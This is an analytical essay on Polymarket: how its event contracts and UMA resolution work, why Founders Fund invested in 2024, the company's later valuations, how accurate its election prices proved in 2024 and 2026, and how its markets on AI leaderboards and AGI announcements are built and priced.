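# Founders Fund's investment in Polymarket and the case for prediction markets as forecasts

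## How Polymarket works and why Founders Fund invested

Polymarket is a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. Shayne Coplan founded the company in New York in 2020, and its customers trade on elections, sports, wars, economic data and celebrity news. Contract prices range from zero to one dollar, and people commonly read a price of 60 cents as a probability of about 60%. In May 2024 the company announced a $45 million funding round led by Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded. Joey Krug, the partner behind the investment, has defended it partly as a bet on a new kind of exchange and partly as a bet on a new source of news. The argument about news depends on what the prices mean, which depends on how the contracts work.

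### A trade at 40 cents

An event contract pays a fixed sum, here $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If Yes shares in a contract on whether a bill will pass by the end of the year cost 40 cents each, a trader pays $40 for 100 of them. If the bill passes, the shares pay $100 and the trader makes $60, or 150% of the stake. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $40. Polymarket's documentation gives the same figures per share. The trader can also sell early. If the price of Yes rises to 70 cents, selling all 100 shares brings in $70, for a profit of $30.

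The payout rule ties the price to a probability. If a trader thinks the chance of passage is p, a Yes share is worth p dollars on average, so buying it at 40 cents gives an expected profit of p − 0.40, which is positive if p is above 40%. A trader who thinks the chance is lower than 40% can buy No at 60 cents for an expected profit of (1 − p) − 0.60, or 0.40 − p. Buying Yes pushes the price up and buying No pushes it down, so the price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and that price is the implied probability.

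The market price is an average of traders' views weighted by money, so a trader with a million dollars counts for far more than one with a hundred. Long shots stay overpriced because betting against them ties up a lot of money for a small return. If Yes trades at 3 cents, a sceptic must tie up 97 cents in No to earn 3, perhaps for a year, and a savings account may pay better. Polymarket pays a variable reward, listed at 4% a year, on positions in eligible markets, which should weaken this effect without removing it. Only the market's track record can show whether events priced at 40 cents happen about 40% of the time, a property forecasters call calibration.

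A Yes share and a No share on the same question together pay $1, and their combined price stays close to $1 because anyone can exchange $1 for one of each, or exchange a pair for $1. If Yes sold for 40 cents and No for 55, a trader could buy both for 95 cents, exchange the pair for $1 and keep 5 cents. If the two sold for $1.05 together, a trader could exchange $1 for a pair and sell both shares. Either trade pushes the combined price back towards $1.

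Traders, not Polymarket, set the prices. They post offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks) in an order book, and the exchange matches them. In a new market, the first price appears when, say, one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, and the exchange turns their combined dollar into one share of each. The percentage on the website is usually the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. In Polymarket's example, a best bid of 34 cents and a best ask of 40 cents give a displayed chance of 37%, although a buyer pays 40 cents and a seller gets 34. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last trade price instead. So in a quiet market, the displayed figure may be the midpoint between two small orders or the price of an old trade. Orders have no size limit, and a large one can move the price a long way.

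Customers now trade in pUSD, a Polymarket token backed in full by USDC, which is a crypto token pegged to the US dollar. An operator matches orders on ordinary computers for speed, and programs on Polygon, a public blockchain, then transfer the money and shares. Polymarket runs a separate exchange for customers in the United States, where a clearing house, Polymarket Clearing, also pays $1 per winning contract.

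### Who decides what happened

A contract pays only after the outcome of the event has been decided, a step called resolution. A price feed automatically resolves markets on whether bitcoin will rise or fall within the hour, but most other markets require judgment. Each market has written rules that specify a source of evidence, an end date and how to handle edge cases, and these rules take precedence over the market's title.

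Polymarket relies on UMA, a blockchain system for settling questions of fact, to resolve these markets. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. An objector must post a matching bond. The first objection starts a second round of proposal and challenge, and a second objection sends the question to the holders of UMA's own token. They debate it on a chat server for a day or two, then hold a vote that lasts about 48 hours. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

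One such vote, in June 2026, concerned a market on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. About $85 million depended on the outcome. Holders of 98.6% of the voting power chose No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), and traders protested on social media. A critic quoted by The Defiant accused large holders of exploiting vague rules to rescue their own positions. The lopsided count does not settle that complaint, because it could result from an easy question or from a few large holders with the same interest.

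Vague wording often causes trouble. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether the company would open its American platform by the close of 2025, on which traders staked over $59 million. In November, the company gave a small group of testers access. Traders disagreed about whether this made the platform "live", and the dispute went to a token vote.

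The voters are often interested parties. According to a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain data, summarised in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. Traders had forced more than 1,150 markets into arbitration by mid-May 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. One prominent voter, "Scout", admitted to voting on contracts while holding them and said the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". This defence has some merit, since people with no stake have little reason to study the rules of an obscure market, but it still seems odd to let people judge disputes they have bet on. Kalshi, Polymarket's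 main rival and a federally regulated exchange, rules on disputes itself. Coplan has called Polymarket's present process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming.

A price read as a forecast therefore estimates the chance that a question will *resolve* Yes under its rules, which can differ from the chance that the event happens. The difference is tiny for a presidential election, but it can account for most of the price when a question depends on how a word such as "launch" or "sell" is interpreted.

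### The 2024 round

Founders Fund invested in the $45 million Series B round alongside Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the investment firms 1confirmation, ParaFi and Dragonfly Capital. Coplan gave CoinDesk this list for *Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Vitalik Buterin Back $45M Investment in Polymarket* but did not disclose the valuation. The company also revealed an earlier $25 million Series A led by the venture firm General Catalyst. Blockworks' *Polymarket gets backing from Vitalik Buterin, Founders Fund in $70M raise* reports that Airbnb's Joe Gebbia and the crypto fund Polychain took part in the Series A. With a $4 million seed round from 2020, the total came to $74 million.

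By then, traders had wagered $202 million on the site in 2024, or roughly $10 million a week. They had bet more than $125 million on the presidential election. Officially, none of these traders were US residents, because a 2022 settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, barred Polymarket from doing business with them.

Krug's short public explanation at the time was that people at Founders Fund habitually checked Polymarket when news broke, and found it a useful complement to social media and the mainstream press. The firm had concluded from this that Polymarket was "the winner in this market". Americans could see the prices but not trade on them, so Krug was describing how people at the firm used Polymarket as readers. This is thin evidence, because it shows that a few professional investors wanted the prices but not whether the prices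 were accurate.

### What Krug added in December 2025

The fuller account comes from an interview Krug gave to a crypto podcast nineteen months later, Bankless' *Is the Crypto-Native Era Coming to an End?* (2025). By then Polymarket was worth billions and Founders Fund had invested a second time, so Krug was recalling a success, and no one else in the interview had the chance to correct the account. Some of it concerns what Krug knew before the deal. The rest describes how large Krug thought in late 2025 that the business might become, and it is unclear how much of that anyone had in mind in early 2024.

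The history begins with Augur, a prediction market on Ethereum that Krug had co-founded years before. People could trade on it, but on some days a single trade cost $50 to $100 in fees, more than the $40 price of the 100 shares in the example above. Krug attributes this partly to inefficient code and partly to the lack of the cheaper networks that now run on top of Ethereum. Augur's design also contributed. Krug and the other builders wanted a market that no government could shut down, and they decentralised even the front end, so that no single company ran the website. They were motivated partly by ideology and partly by fear, as Krug believed that US officials would try to jail anyone who built a prediction market in a more ordinary way.

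Krug now thinks that Augur came too early and that some of those choices were wrong. Polymarket made nearly the opposite choices, with a conventional website, dollar tokens and a central operator to match orders, keeping the blockchain for settlement. But Krug also calls the problem a catch-22, because an easier product would have exposed Augur's founders to the authorities. On this account, Polymarket's advantage was largely timing, along with Coplan's willingness to take legal risks that Krug would have declined. Krug said in the same interview that crypto has still not fully solved the old problem of getting facts about the outside world onto a blockchain, which Polymarket relies on UMA's voters to do.

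Coplan had known Krug since the Augur days, when he sent in suggestions for the user interface. Soon after starting Polymarket he approached Krug, who discouraged him, saying that many people had tried prediction markets and none of the markets had taken off. But Krug set him a target of $4 million or $5 million in bets a week, reasoning that if he could reach that, he could reach $50 million. In late 2023 Coplan called to say the site had reached $5 million a week, and reminded Krug of the promise. He said the bets came from a fairly diverse set of markets, some on elections and some on miscellaneous news, and that the company had learned how to create new markets that people would bet in. Krug asked another partner for a second opinion, and they called Coplan back about a day later to say yes.

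Krug dates the investment to about February or March 2024. Other investors then joined the round, and the company announced everything together in May. The firm took a real risk by committing after a few good weeks, well before the summer and autumn of the presidential campaign. Krug recalls December 2023 as the low point of the volume chart compared with what followed. The test is a rule of thumb, and Krug offered no derivation for it. It measures whether people want to trade, so a market can pass it even if its prices are poorly calibrated.

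The remaining arguments are about size, and Krug's favourite seems to be that Polymarket has a large audience that never bets. Krug estimated that the site ranked third or fourth in web traffic in its field, behind the brokerage Robinhood and the crypto exchange Coinbase, and that most visitors came only to see the odds, often unaware that the site used crypto. CoinDesk's *Polymarket on the Verge of Raising $200M at $1B Valuation* (2025) reports that the site had 15.9 million visits in May 2025, more than the betting sites FanDuel, DraftKings or Betfair. That makes a large audience plausible, but it does not show how many of those visitors placed a bet. Krug's argument extends the 2024 one from the habit of one office to millions of people. Readers pay nothing, so the argument depends on somebody buying the data, and by the time of the interview there was a candidate, as the next round of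 financing shows.

Hedge funds are the other prospective customers. A fund that expects a certain candidate to win, or a certain war to end, usually has to bet through a proxy such as shares, currencies or bonds. It must then predict both the event and how the proxy will react. Krug gave the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which predicted a US election correctly but still lost money on its trades. With an event contract, the fund only has to predict the event. The obstacle is low liquidity, which makes it hard to trade without moving the price. At the 34-cent bid and 40-cent ask used earlier, a fund that bought and immediately sold again would lose 15% of its stake, and it would lose a larger share on a big order. Krug granted that the markets on geopolitics and economics were at a very early stage. Most of the funds had yet to appear, but he expected them to arrive as liquidity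 improved.

Krug compared today's sportsbooks to the bucket shops of the early 1900s, where customers bet on share prices against a house that charged a lot and cut off anyone who won too often. An exchange has no reason to cut off winners, because it earns its fee whichever side is right. It can charge less and draw much more volume. Krug thought prediction markets might come to rival the market value of the futures exchange CME or Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange. He expected them always to trade less than the stock market, but to charge somewhat higher fees and need less capital and fewer staff.

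The firm did not have to believe all of this to invest. Krug described looking for a "line of sight" to a return of 50 to 100 times the money, and said that an investor sometimes does not think much beyond that point until the market has developed. That return was a hurdle for making the investment, and Krug did not present it as an expected result. Founders Fund also claims to judge the founder first and the idea second. If so, Coplan and the years of acquaintance with him mattered more to the decision than any of the arguments about hedge funds.

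### What the stake became worth

Founders Fund led another round in the summer of 2025, but reports of its size and valuation differ. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Seeks Funding at a Valuation of Up to $15 Billion* (2025) reported $200 million at a $1 billion valuation, while The Block's *Polymarket discloses past funding rounds totaling $205 million* (2025) reported Coplan's later figures of $150 million at $1.2 billion. The amounts probably differ because the larger one includes earlier funding. CoinDesk reported that the $200 million included $50 million of earlier, unannounced money, and Coplan disclosed a previously secret $55 million round from 2024, led by Blockchain Capital at a $350 million valuation.

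A much larger investor, ICE, followed within months. In October 2025 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion at a valuation of about $8 billion before the new money, and to distribute Polymarket's data to financial institutions around the world (ICE, 2025). The deal gave Polymarket a buyer for its odds as information, and two months later Krug compared Polymarket with ICE, among other companies. ICE paid $1 billion at once. It added $600 million in March 2026 and expected to buy up to $40 million of securities from existing holders, which would complete its obligations, according to ICE's *Intercontinental Exchange Announces New $600 Million Investment in Polymarket* (2026). The total is therefore at most $1.64 billion, less than the $2 billion in the headlines.

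The next large investment came from a politically connected fund, 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The fund first bought in during 2025, as reported in Axios' *Donald Trump Jr.'s VC firm bets on Polymarket*. By September 2026 it was putting about $300 million into a round of roughly $1 billion that valued Polymarket at $21 billion, up from about $15 billion earlier in the year, according to Dina (2026), in *Trump Jr's fund 1789 Capital leads a $1bn round*. On September 2, *1789 Capital Is Leading a ~$1 Billion Polymarket Round* (2026) warned against treating the round as closed because it was still in progress. No report of a close had appeared by early December, so the $21 billion valuation is still under negotiation.

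We can't tell whether the 2024 investment cleared Krug's hurdle, because Coplan did not disclose what Founders Fund paid. He attached the $350 million figure that circulates for that year to the Blockchain Capital round, though *Investors are valuing Polymarket $7 billion less than archrival Kalshi* (Kubinec, 2026) used it as the starting point for the company's rise. For the company's value to have grown fifty times by the time it reached $21 billion, it must have started at $420 million or less. For it to have grown a hundred times, it must have started at $210 million or less.

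The return on the 2025 investment is easier to estimate. The company's valuation has risen from $1.2 billion to $15 billion, or 12.5 times the starting figure, and will reach 17.5 times if the latest round closes on the reported terms. The return per share is lower because each round creates new shares. ICE's first $1 billion, invested at a pre-money valuation of $8 billion, bought a ninth of the company and reduced every earlier holder's stake by a ninth. The gains are also on paper. The only known chance to sell in these rounds was ICE's offer to buy up to $40 million of shares from existing holders, whom it did not name.

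## What Polymarket's election prices showed

Krug's argument about readers only works if the prices give them information they could not get from polls and the press. Coplan makes a stronger claim in CBS News' *Polymarket CEO says his prediction market is "the most accurate thing we…"*, and the only exception he allowed was that someone might one day build "a super crystal ball". The 2024 presidential campaign was the first long public test. Polymarket's traders were early to price in one big story, got the next one wrong, and disagreed with the polling models for the last month.

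### From Biden's withdrawal to the October gap

Within days of Joe Biden's June 27 debate with Donald Trump, traders raised the odds of Biden quitting the race from 20% to 70%. He withdrew more than three weeks after the debate. Before the debate, few pundits had dared to suggest he would quit, according to Fortune (2024). But the price jumped only after the televised debate, so the traders were quick to interpret public news and had not uncovered hidden information.

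On August 5, 2024, Polymarket's prices implied a 68% chance that Kamala Harris would choose Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, as her running mate, and a 23% chance that she would choose Minnesota's, Tim Walz. She chose Walz the next day. Forecasts of 68% should be wrong about a third of the time, so this miss is only weak evidence against the market's accuracy. The choice was also hard for a crowd to predict, because only Harris and a few advisers had useful information.

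Polymarket's prices began to diverge from the models' forecasts in October. On October 7, Polymarket put Trump's chance of winning at 53.3%, while FiveThirtyEight's polling model put Harris's at 55% and two rival markets put hers at about 51%. Nate Silver, a paid adviser to Polymarket whose own model agreed with FiveThirtyEight's, said the swing was larger than the news justified. By October 18, Trump's chance on Polymarket had risen to 60%. Traders still expected Harris to win the popular vote, with her chance at 61.9% in mid-October according to Fortune, but Trump won both the election and the popular vote.

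### The French trader

A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Political Wire's *A Mystery $30 Million Wave of Pro-Trump Bets* (2024), linked the October rise in Trump's odds to four accounts that had bet about $30 million on him. Odds in other betting markets then moved the same way, according to the report, and Elon Musk had pointed out Trump's lead to his 200 million followers. Some people suspected that someone was placing the bets to make Trump appear to have momentum.

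On October 24, Polymarket announced that its investigation had traced all four accounts to one French trader with a background in finance. Fortune reported that the company found no manipulation, only a position "based on personal views of the election". Polymarket had an interest in finding no manipulation, but later evidence supports its conclusion.

The trader, who gave his name as Théo, told the Journal that he had no political agenda and only wanted to make money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets is only doing it…*, reports that one of Théo's accounts placed more than 450 bets against Harris over ten hours, ranging from $5 to tens of thousands of dollars. He split up his purchases to avoid pushing up the price he was paying, whereas a propagandist would have wanted the price to jump.

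Théo thought that the polls were missing Trump voters, as they had in 2016 and 2020. He noticed that Trump did better in polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote, which let shy supporters answer without revealing their own choice. He then paid for his own poll to check, The Block reported after the election. The day before the vote, the four accounts were down about $3 million. De Mott reported in *The Polymarket 'whale' actually made $85 million, far more than originally thought* that the analytics firm Chainalysis first linked him to nine accounts and $78.7 million in profit, and later to as many as eleven accounts and more than $85 million.

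Théo's effect on the price is uncertain. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5% over the last month, 2.4 points above Kalshi's and one to two points above those of the Betfair exchange and British bookmakers. They did not try to estimate how much of the gap Théo caused. He may have caused only part of it, since the exchanges had different customers. The gap could also understate his effect if traders elsewhere were copying Polymarket.

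Théo's trading is a very good example for people who believe that money brings in information. The prospect of profit led him, a private citizen, to commission research that pollsters had not done, and his trades moved the price towards the eventual result. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) points out that moving the price went against his own interest, since each purchase made the next one more expensive. But readers in October could see only the price and didn't know about the poll, and the same orders from a rich partisan with no research would have moved the price just as far. Even the economist Rajiv Sethi, who has studied these markets for years, told the Journal that manipulation was the likely cause, and withdrew the suggestion two weeks later when Théo's motive became known.

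Other traders can correct a false price if they have enough money and confidence to bet against it. In a simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a large biased trader needed about 40% of all the capital in the market to cause meaningful error, and the distortion was temporary. That threshold depends on the model's settings, so it is only a rough guide to a real election.

Suspicion of a Republican lean continued after the election. The government dropped its investigations of Polymarket in July 2025. The next month Coplan appointed Donald Trump Jr. of 1789 Capital to the advisory board, and 1789 Capital invested about $10 million. The worry is that the company was buying protection. Coplan denied this to CBS News, saying that a young entrepreneur needed help dealing with an administration that was "pro-crypto, and pro-Polymarket". These ties do not bias the prices directly,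 because traders set them, but the company has some influence over what readers see because it decides which questions to list and which odds to advertise.

### How little one election proves

Trump's victory was weak evidence that Polymarket had beaten the polls, though it was widely taken as proof. Suppose one forecaster gives Trump a 60% chance and another gives him 50%. His win was 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the first by only about 55 to 45.

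More elections would help distinguish the better forecaster, but slowly. Even if 60% is always the correct probability, the favourite loses four times in ten. Each win multiplies the evidence for the better forecaster by 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. The average gain per election, in logarithms, is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02, so it would take about 150 independent elections to build up a factor of 20 in that forecaster's favour.

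Crane and Strumpf compared markets and models on many 2024 races using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. They averaged daily scores over the final month, or over the days a contract traded if Kalshi listed it later.

| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | House districts |
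|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The House column covers 24 districts, of which Polymarket listed only 16. On those 16, Kalshi scored 0.223.

The markets' biggest lead is in the presidential column, which covers thirty days of forecasts of a single outcome. Since Trump won, whoever gave him the highest chance got the best score. If Harris had won, a steady 59.5% for Trump would have scored 0.354, worse than the models, which would still have scored near 0.25. The battleground states have much the same problem, because Trump won all seven and their results tend to move together.

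The Senate races are more varied, and there the exchanges barely beat FiveThirtyEight. In the House districts, FiveThirtyEight won clearly. Crane and Strumpf attribute this to thin trading, as Kalshi's contracts on those districts drew only $236,000 in total, though they grant that six days of trading is too short a sample to be sure. They also calculated that a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight and bet against Kalshi's prices would have lost 92 cents per dollar on the presidency but made 5 cents on the Senate and 58 cents on the House. The presidential figure again depends on one result.

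### Accuracy across 2,500 markets

Polymarket did worse than two other exchanges in *Prediction Markets?*, a study by Clinton and Huang, political scientists at Vanderbilt University. The study examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges over the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. The market favoured the outcome that occurred in 93% of cases on PredictIt, a small exchange that capped each trader at $850 per contract, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

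*Price as Focal Point* (2026) treats these figures as evidence that the most widely cited exchange produced the worst forecasts, but the raw percentages can't show this because the exchanges covered different questions. Polymarket listed many markets on questions such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech, and such markets were the least accurate on every exchange. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that after Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of question, Polymarket and Kalshi no longer differed significantly in accuracy, although PredictIt remained ahead.

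Counting correct favourites is also a poor test of probabilities, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. If an exchange were perfectly calibrated and its favourites traded at 67 cents on average, they would win 67% of the time, so that hit rate would not be a fault in its forecasts.

Clinton and Huang's evidence that the markets were inefficient is harder to dismiss. If prices reflect all the available information, identical contracts should cost about the same on every exchange. They found that presidential prices differed between exchanges and that the daily changes were only weakly related. The Harris and Trump prices should have added up to $1 but did not on 62 of the 65 days before the election, and the opportunities for risk-free profit grew as the vote approached. Prices in the national market also tended to jump and then partly reverse, which suggests that traders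 overreacted to news. A two-point move in a day is therefore weak evidence that a candidate's chances have changed.

Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy* tracks 6,810 electoral markets on Polymarket and Kalshi. One day before an election, the combined Brier score is 0.08, and the favourite has won 85.9% of the elections listed on both platforms. These are good results, but many races are no longer in doubt by then. Prices a month or two ahead would be more useful but harder to get right.

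### Who sets the prices

A small minority of Polymarket users does most of the trading. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, analysed 1.14 billion Polymarket trades by 3.1 million wallets and found that 1% of the wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. Trading is probably even more concentrated when measured by person, since one person can own several wallets, as Théo did.

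This need not make the prices worse. Economists have long suspected that a few active, dispassionate traders set the price while everyone else bets on their favourites. Crane and Strumpf tested this with anonymised records from Kalshi. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which candidate they bet on was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris and had the worst returns.

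The lack of political bias among heavy traders is useful evidence against the complaint that markets full of young men must lean towards Trump (86% of Kalshi's election traders were male). The returns are less convincing, because anyone who backed Trump in 2024 looks skilled afterwards. Kalshi's records also do not show who set the price on Polymarket, where one trader could hold tens of millions of dollars in a single position.

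Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that two blockchain firms separately concluded in 2024 that a large part of Polymarket's volume might be wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or an accomplice to inflate activity. Polymarket replied that its terms forbid manipulation and that its transparency lets the market decide. Wash trades don't necessarily distort the price, but they make a market look deeper than it is. They also weaken Krug's original test of $5 million a week, because a site could pass it without that much real demand.

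### The 2026 midterms

*Gambling on Democracy* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, counted 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races across Kalshi and Polymarket's two exchanges by August 2026, compared with 463 in 2024. On Polymarket, 87% of the markets had drawn less than $10,000. Théo needed millions of dollars to shift the presidential odds, but in 69% of the Polymarket congressional markets with live orders, $100 was enough to move the price by 5 cents or more. Even a campaign volunteer could shift the odds on an obscure House seat.

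The year's primaries had already produced some bad misses. In August, prices on both exchanges implied about a 95% chance that Francesca Hong would win the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, but David Crowley won by less than half a percentage point. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, notes that the polls had also pointed to an easy win for Hong, so the markets seem to have repeated the polls' mistake. Traders had also given Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of advancing in the Los Angeles mayoral race and Thomas Massie a similar chance of winning a Kentucky primary, and both lost.

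Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied that "5% is not 0%". This is correct, since favourites should lose about five of every hundred races that the exchanges price at 95%. But the same reasoning weakens the boasts about 2024. Polymarket also deleted a post that had advertised Hong's 96%. A confident forecast that fails is stronger evidence than a mild one that succeeds. Crowley's win was four times as likely under a forecast of 80% for Hong as under one of 95%, while the equivalent factor for Trump's win was 1.2. Still, these cases became news because they were surprises, so they can't be used to estimate how often the markets fail.

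The markets got the main result right in November, when Democrats took both houses of Congress and won Senate seats in Texas and Ohio. The best-known miss was in South Carolina, where both exchanges gave the Republican, Darline Graham, a 70% chance on the afternoon of the vote, but the Democrat, Annie Andrews, won. According to Reuters' *Democrat Andrews' South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026), neither party had considered the race competitive until the last few weeks, and Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. Given this, a 30% chance for Andrews may have been a useful warning.

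A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate (*Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*, 2026). That figure means little without a list of the races it covers. Traders had bet on 460 of the 470 congressional seats by August, and anyone can predict most of those correctly by picking the party that already holds the seat.

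Whether the markets beat the polls depends on when in the campaign they are compared. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, judged that the markets largely beat late polls at picking the winners of several key races. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the campaign the markets did no better than forecasts built on polls and other indicators. They pulled ahead as Election Day approached and the polls became outdated. Traders could still react to news that pollsters had no time to measure. Crane and Strumpf's comparison for 2024 covers only the final month, so it may show the markets at their best.

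### Where the trading went

Politics is now a small part of Polymarket's business. The Pew Research Center found that politics made up 69.4% of trading volume in October 2024 and 5.6% in July 2026, while sports rose from 25.2% to 82.4%. Political trading fell from about $3.0 billion to roughly $0.7 billion a month, while total trading grew to $12.9 billion. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because October 2024 was the last full month of a presidential campaign and July 2026 was a quiet month before the midterms. Some interest in US elections had also moved to Kalshi. By August 2026, Kalshi's trading on congressional races was nearly twice its total for the whole 2024 cycle, while Polymarket's was just over half of its own 2024 total.

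The shift to sports weakens the argument that Polymarket's growth serves the public. Asterisk (2026) describes the long-held hope that more bettors would make markets more accurate and improve society's foresight. But a bettor on a football match adds nothing to the forecast for a Senate race, and Clinton and Huang found that busier political markets were no more accurate once they accounted for the type of question. Sports could still help indirectly if fees from football pay for political markets that would lose money on their own. That may satisfy an investor, but the billions wagered on sports measure demand for betting, so the case that Polymarket informs the public has to rest on the much smaller political markets and how well they forecast.

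## Markets on AI, insiders at AI companies and AI traders

Polymarket's AI markets are small compared with its political ones. Around April 2026, Polymarket Explorer's *Chatgpt Markets* showed about $2.06 million of trading by some 4,500 traders in contracts tagged "ChatGPT". People bet on AI companies' finances, which company will lead a ranking of models, when a company will release its next model, and whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Good public forecasts on these questions would be valuable, but many of the people who know the answers work at a few companies.

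### Which model is best

The monthly "best AI model" contracts define "best" as first place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. If companies remain tied after the other tie-breaks, alphabetical order decides, so Google would beat xAI under the rules reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

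On October 13, 2026, Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of leading at the end of that month and Anthropic 23%. Meta had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after launching its Muse Wonder models, and OpenAI was below 1%. A model can be much better at research or long programming tasks without winning more votes on everyday prompts, so *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reads too much into these prices when it treats them as a measure of each company's strength in developing AI.

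Another leaderboard had a very different order. In August, Kalshi had a market on which company would lead the coding table of LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions change regularly so that models can't memorise the answers. Anthropic was first with 85.99 points, OpenAI held four of the top six places, and Google's best model was sixteenth with 78.89, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The two snapshots are seven weeks apart, so new models may explain part of the difference, but the tables also measure different skills.

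A single leaderboard setting could have made two markets on the best AI model resolve to different companies. Both markets used the same Arena table at the same hour on November 30, 2025. One used scores with "style control" off (Accrue, *Which company has best AI model end of November?*), and the other used scores with it on (Accrue, *Which company has top AI model end of November?*). Style control adjusts for features such as length and formatting that sway voters.

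The election studies covered political contracts and did not measure the accuracy of AI ones. In the Kalshi market, traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight outside experts gave it a median chance of 35.0% and put OpenAI slightly ahead at 36.7%. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would win, in which case all nine listed contracts would pay nothing. The market settles on December 31. If Anthropic wins, the traders will have given that outcome about 1.7 times the probability the panel did (0.60/0.35). If it loses, the panel will have given that outcome about 1.6 times the probability the traders did (0.65/0.40). Both ratios are too small for the result to settle who forecasts better.

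Thin trading makes some of these prices almost meaningless. In late July, Polymarket's contract on Google having the best model at the end of December stood at 12 cents on $1,400 of trading, and OpenAI's at 9 cents on $194, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. A placeholder called "Company B" showed 50 cents, although nobody had traded it. A market on how high any model's Arena score would go had done better, with $89,000 from 378 traders in Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*

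Financial questions draw somewhat more money. In early November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed $319,365 of trading and a 65.5% chance that the company would go public at between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. It also showed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, but that was just the midpoint of a very wide gap between the prices for buying and selling Yes. Yes cost 11.1 cents, and No cost 96.8 cents, which amounts to selling Yes at 3.2 cents.

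Contracts tied to releases can resolve in unexpected ways. Polymarket Explorer's *Next xAI Model* gives the rules for a contract on the new model's Arena debut. A release counts only if the public can use the model, so a name that appears on the company's website by mistake does not qualify. The market resolves No if Arena has published no score by the end of the seventh day after the release, so a delay at Arena could produce a No even for an excellent model.

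### AGI by 2031, at 73 cents

Polymarket lists a contract on whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI. Kalshi's version covers any company and has longer deadlines. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows prices of 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. The company must explicitly say it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "near-AGI" do not count. The price is therefore a forecast of what a company will say. A company might make the announcement early to impress investors, or avoid the term for years for legal or political reasons.

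Long shots stay overpriced because betting against them ties up money, and the effect is larger when the deadline is distant. Suppose an event has a true chance of 2%, the market has four years to run, and a bank pays 4% a year. A dollar in the bank grows to 1.04⁴, or about $1.17. If Yes costs y dollars, a No share costs 1 − y and has a 98% chance of paying $1. Betting No beats the bank on average only if 0.98/(1 − y) is greater than 1.17, which means that Yes must cost more than about 16 cents. A trader who is sure that the chance is 2% would therefore not bet against Yes at 15 cents.

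Buyers of Yes face the same cost, so they would want to pay less than 0.02/1.17, or about 1.7 cents. At prices between 1.7 and 16 cents, neither side has a financial reason to trade, and a few enthusiasts can hold the price up. The upper limit falls as the deadline approaches, to about 6 cents with a year left and 2.3 cents with a month left, so this effect should now barely change the price of the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027.

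For a price of 73 cents, the same calculation gives a true chance of about 68% to 85%. At high prices, tied-up money is more likely to keep the price too low than too high, because Yes buyers put up more money per share than No buyers.

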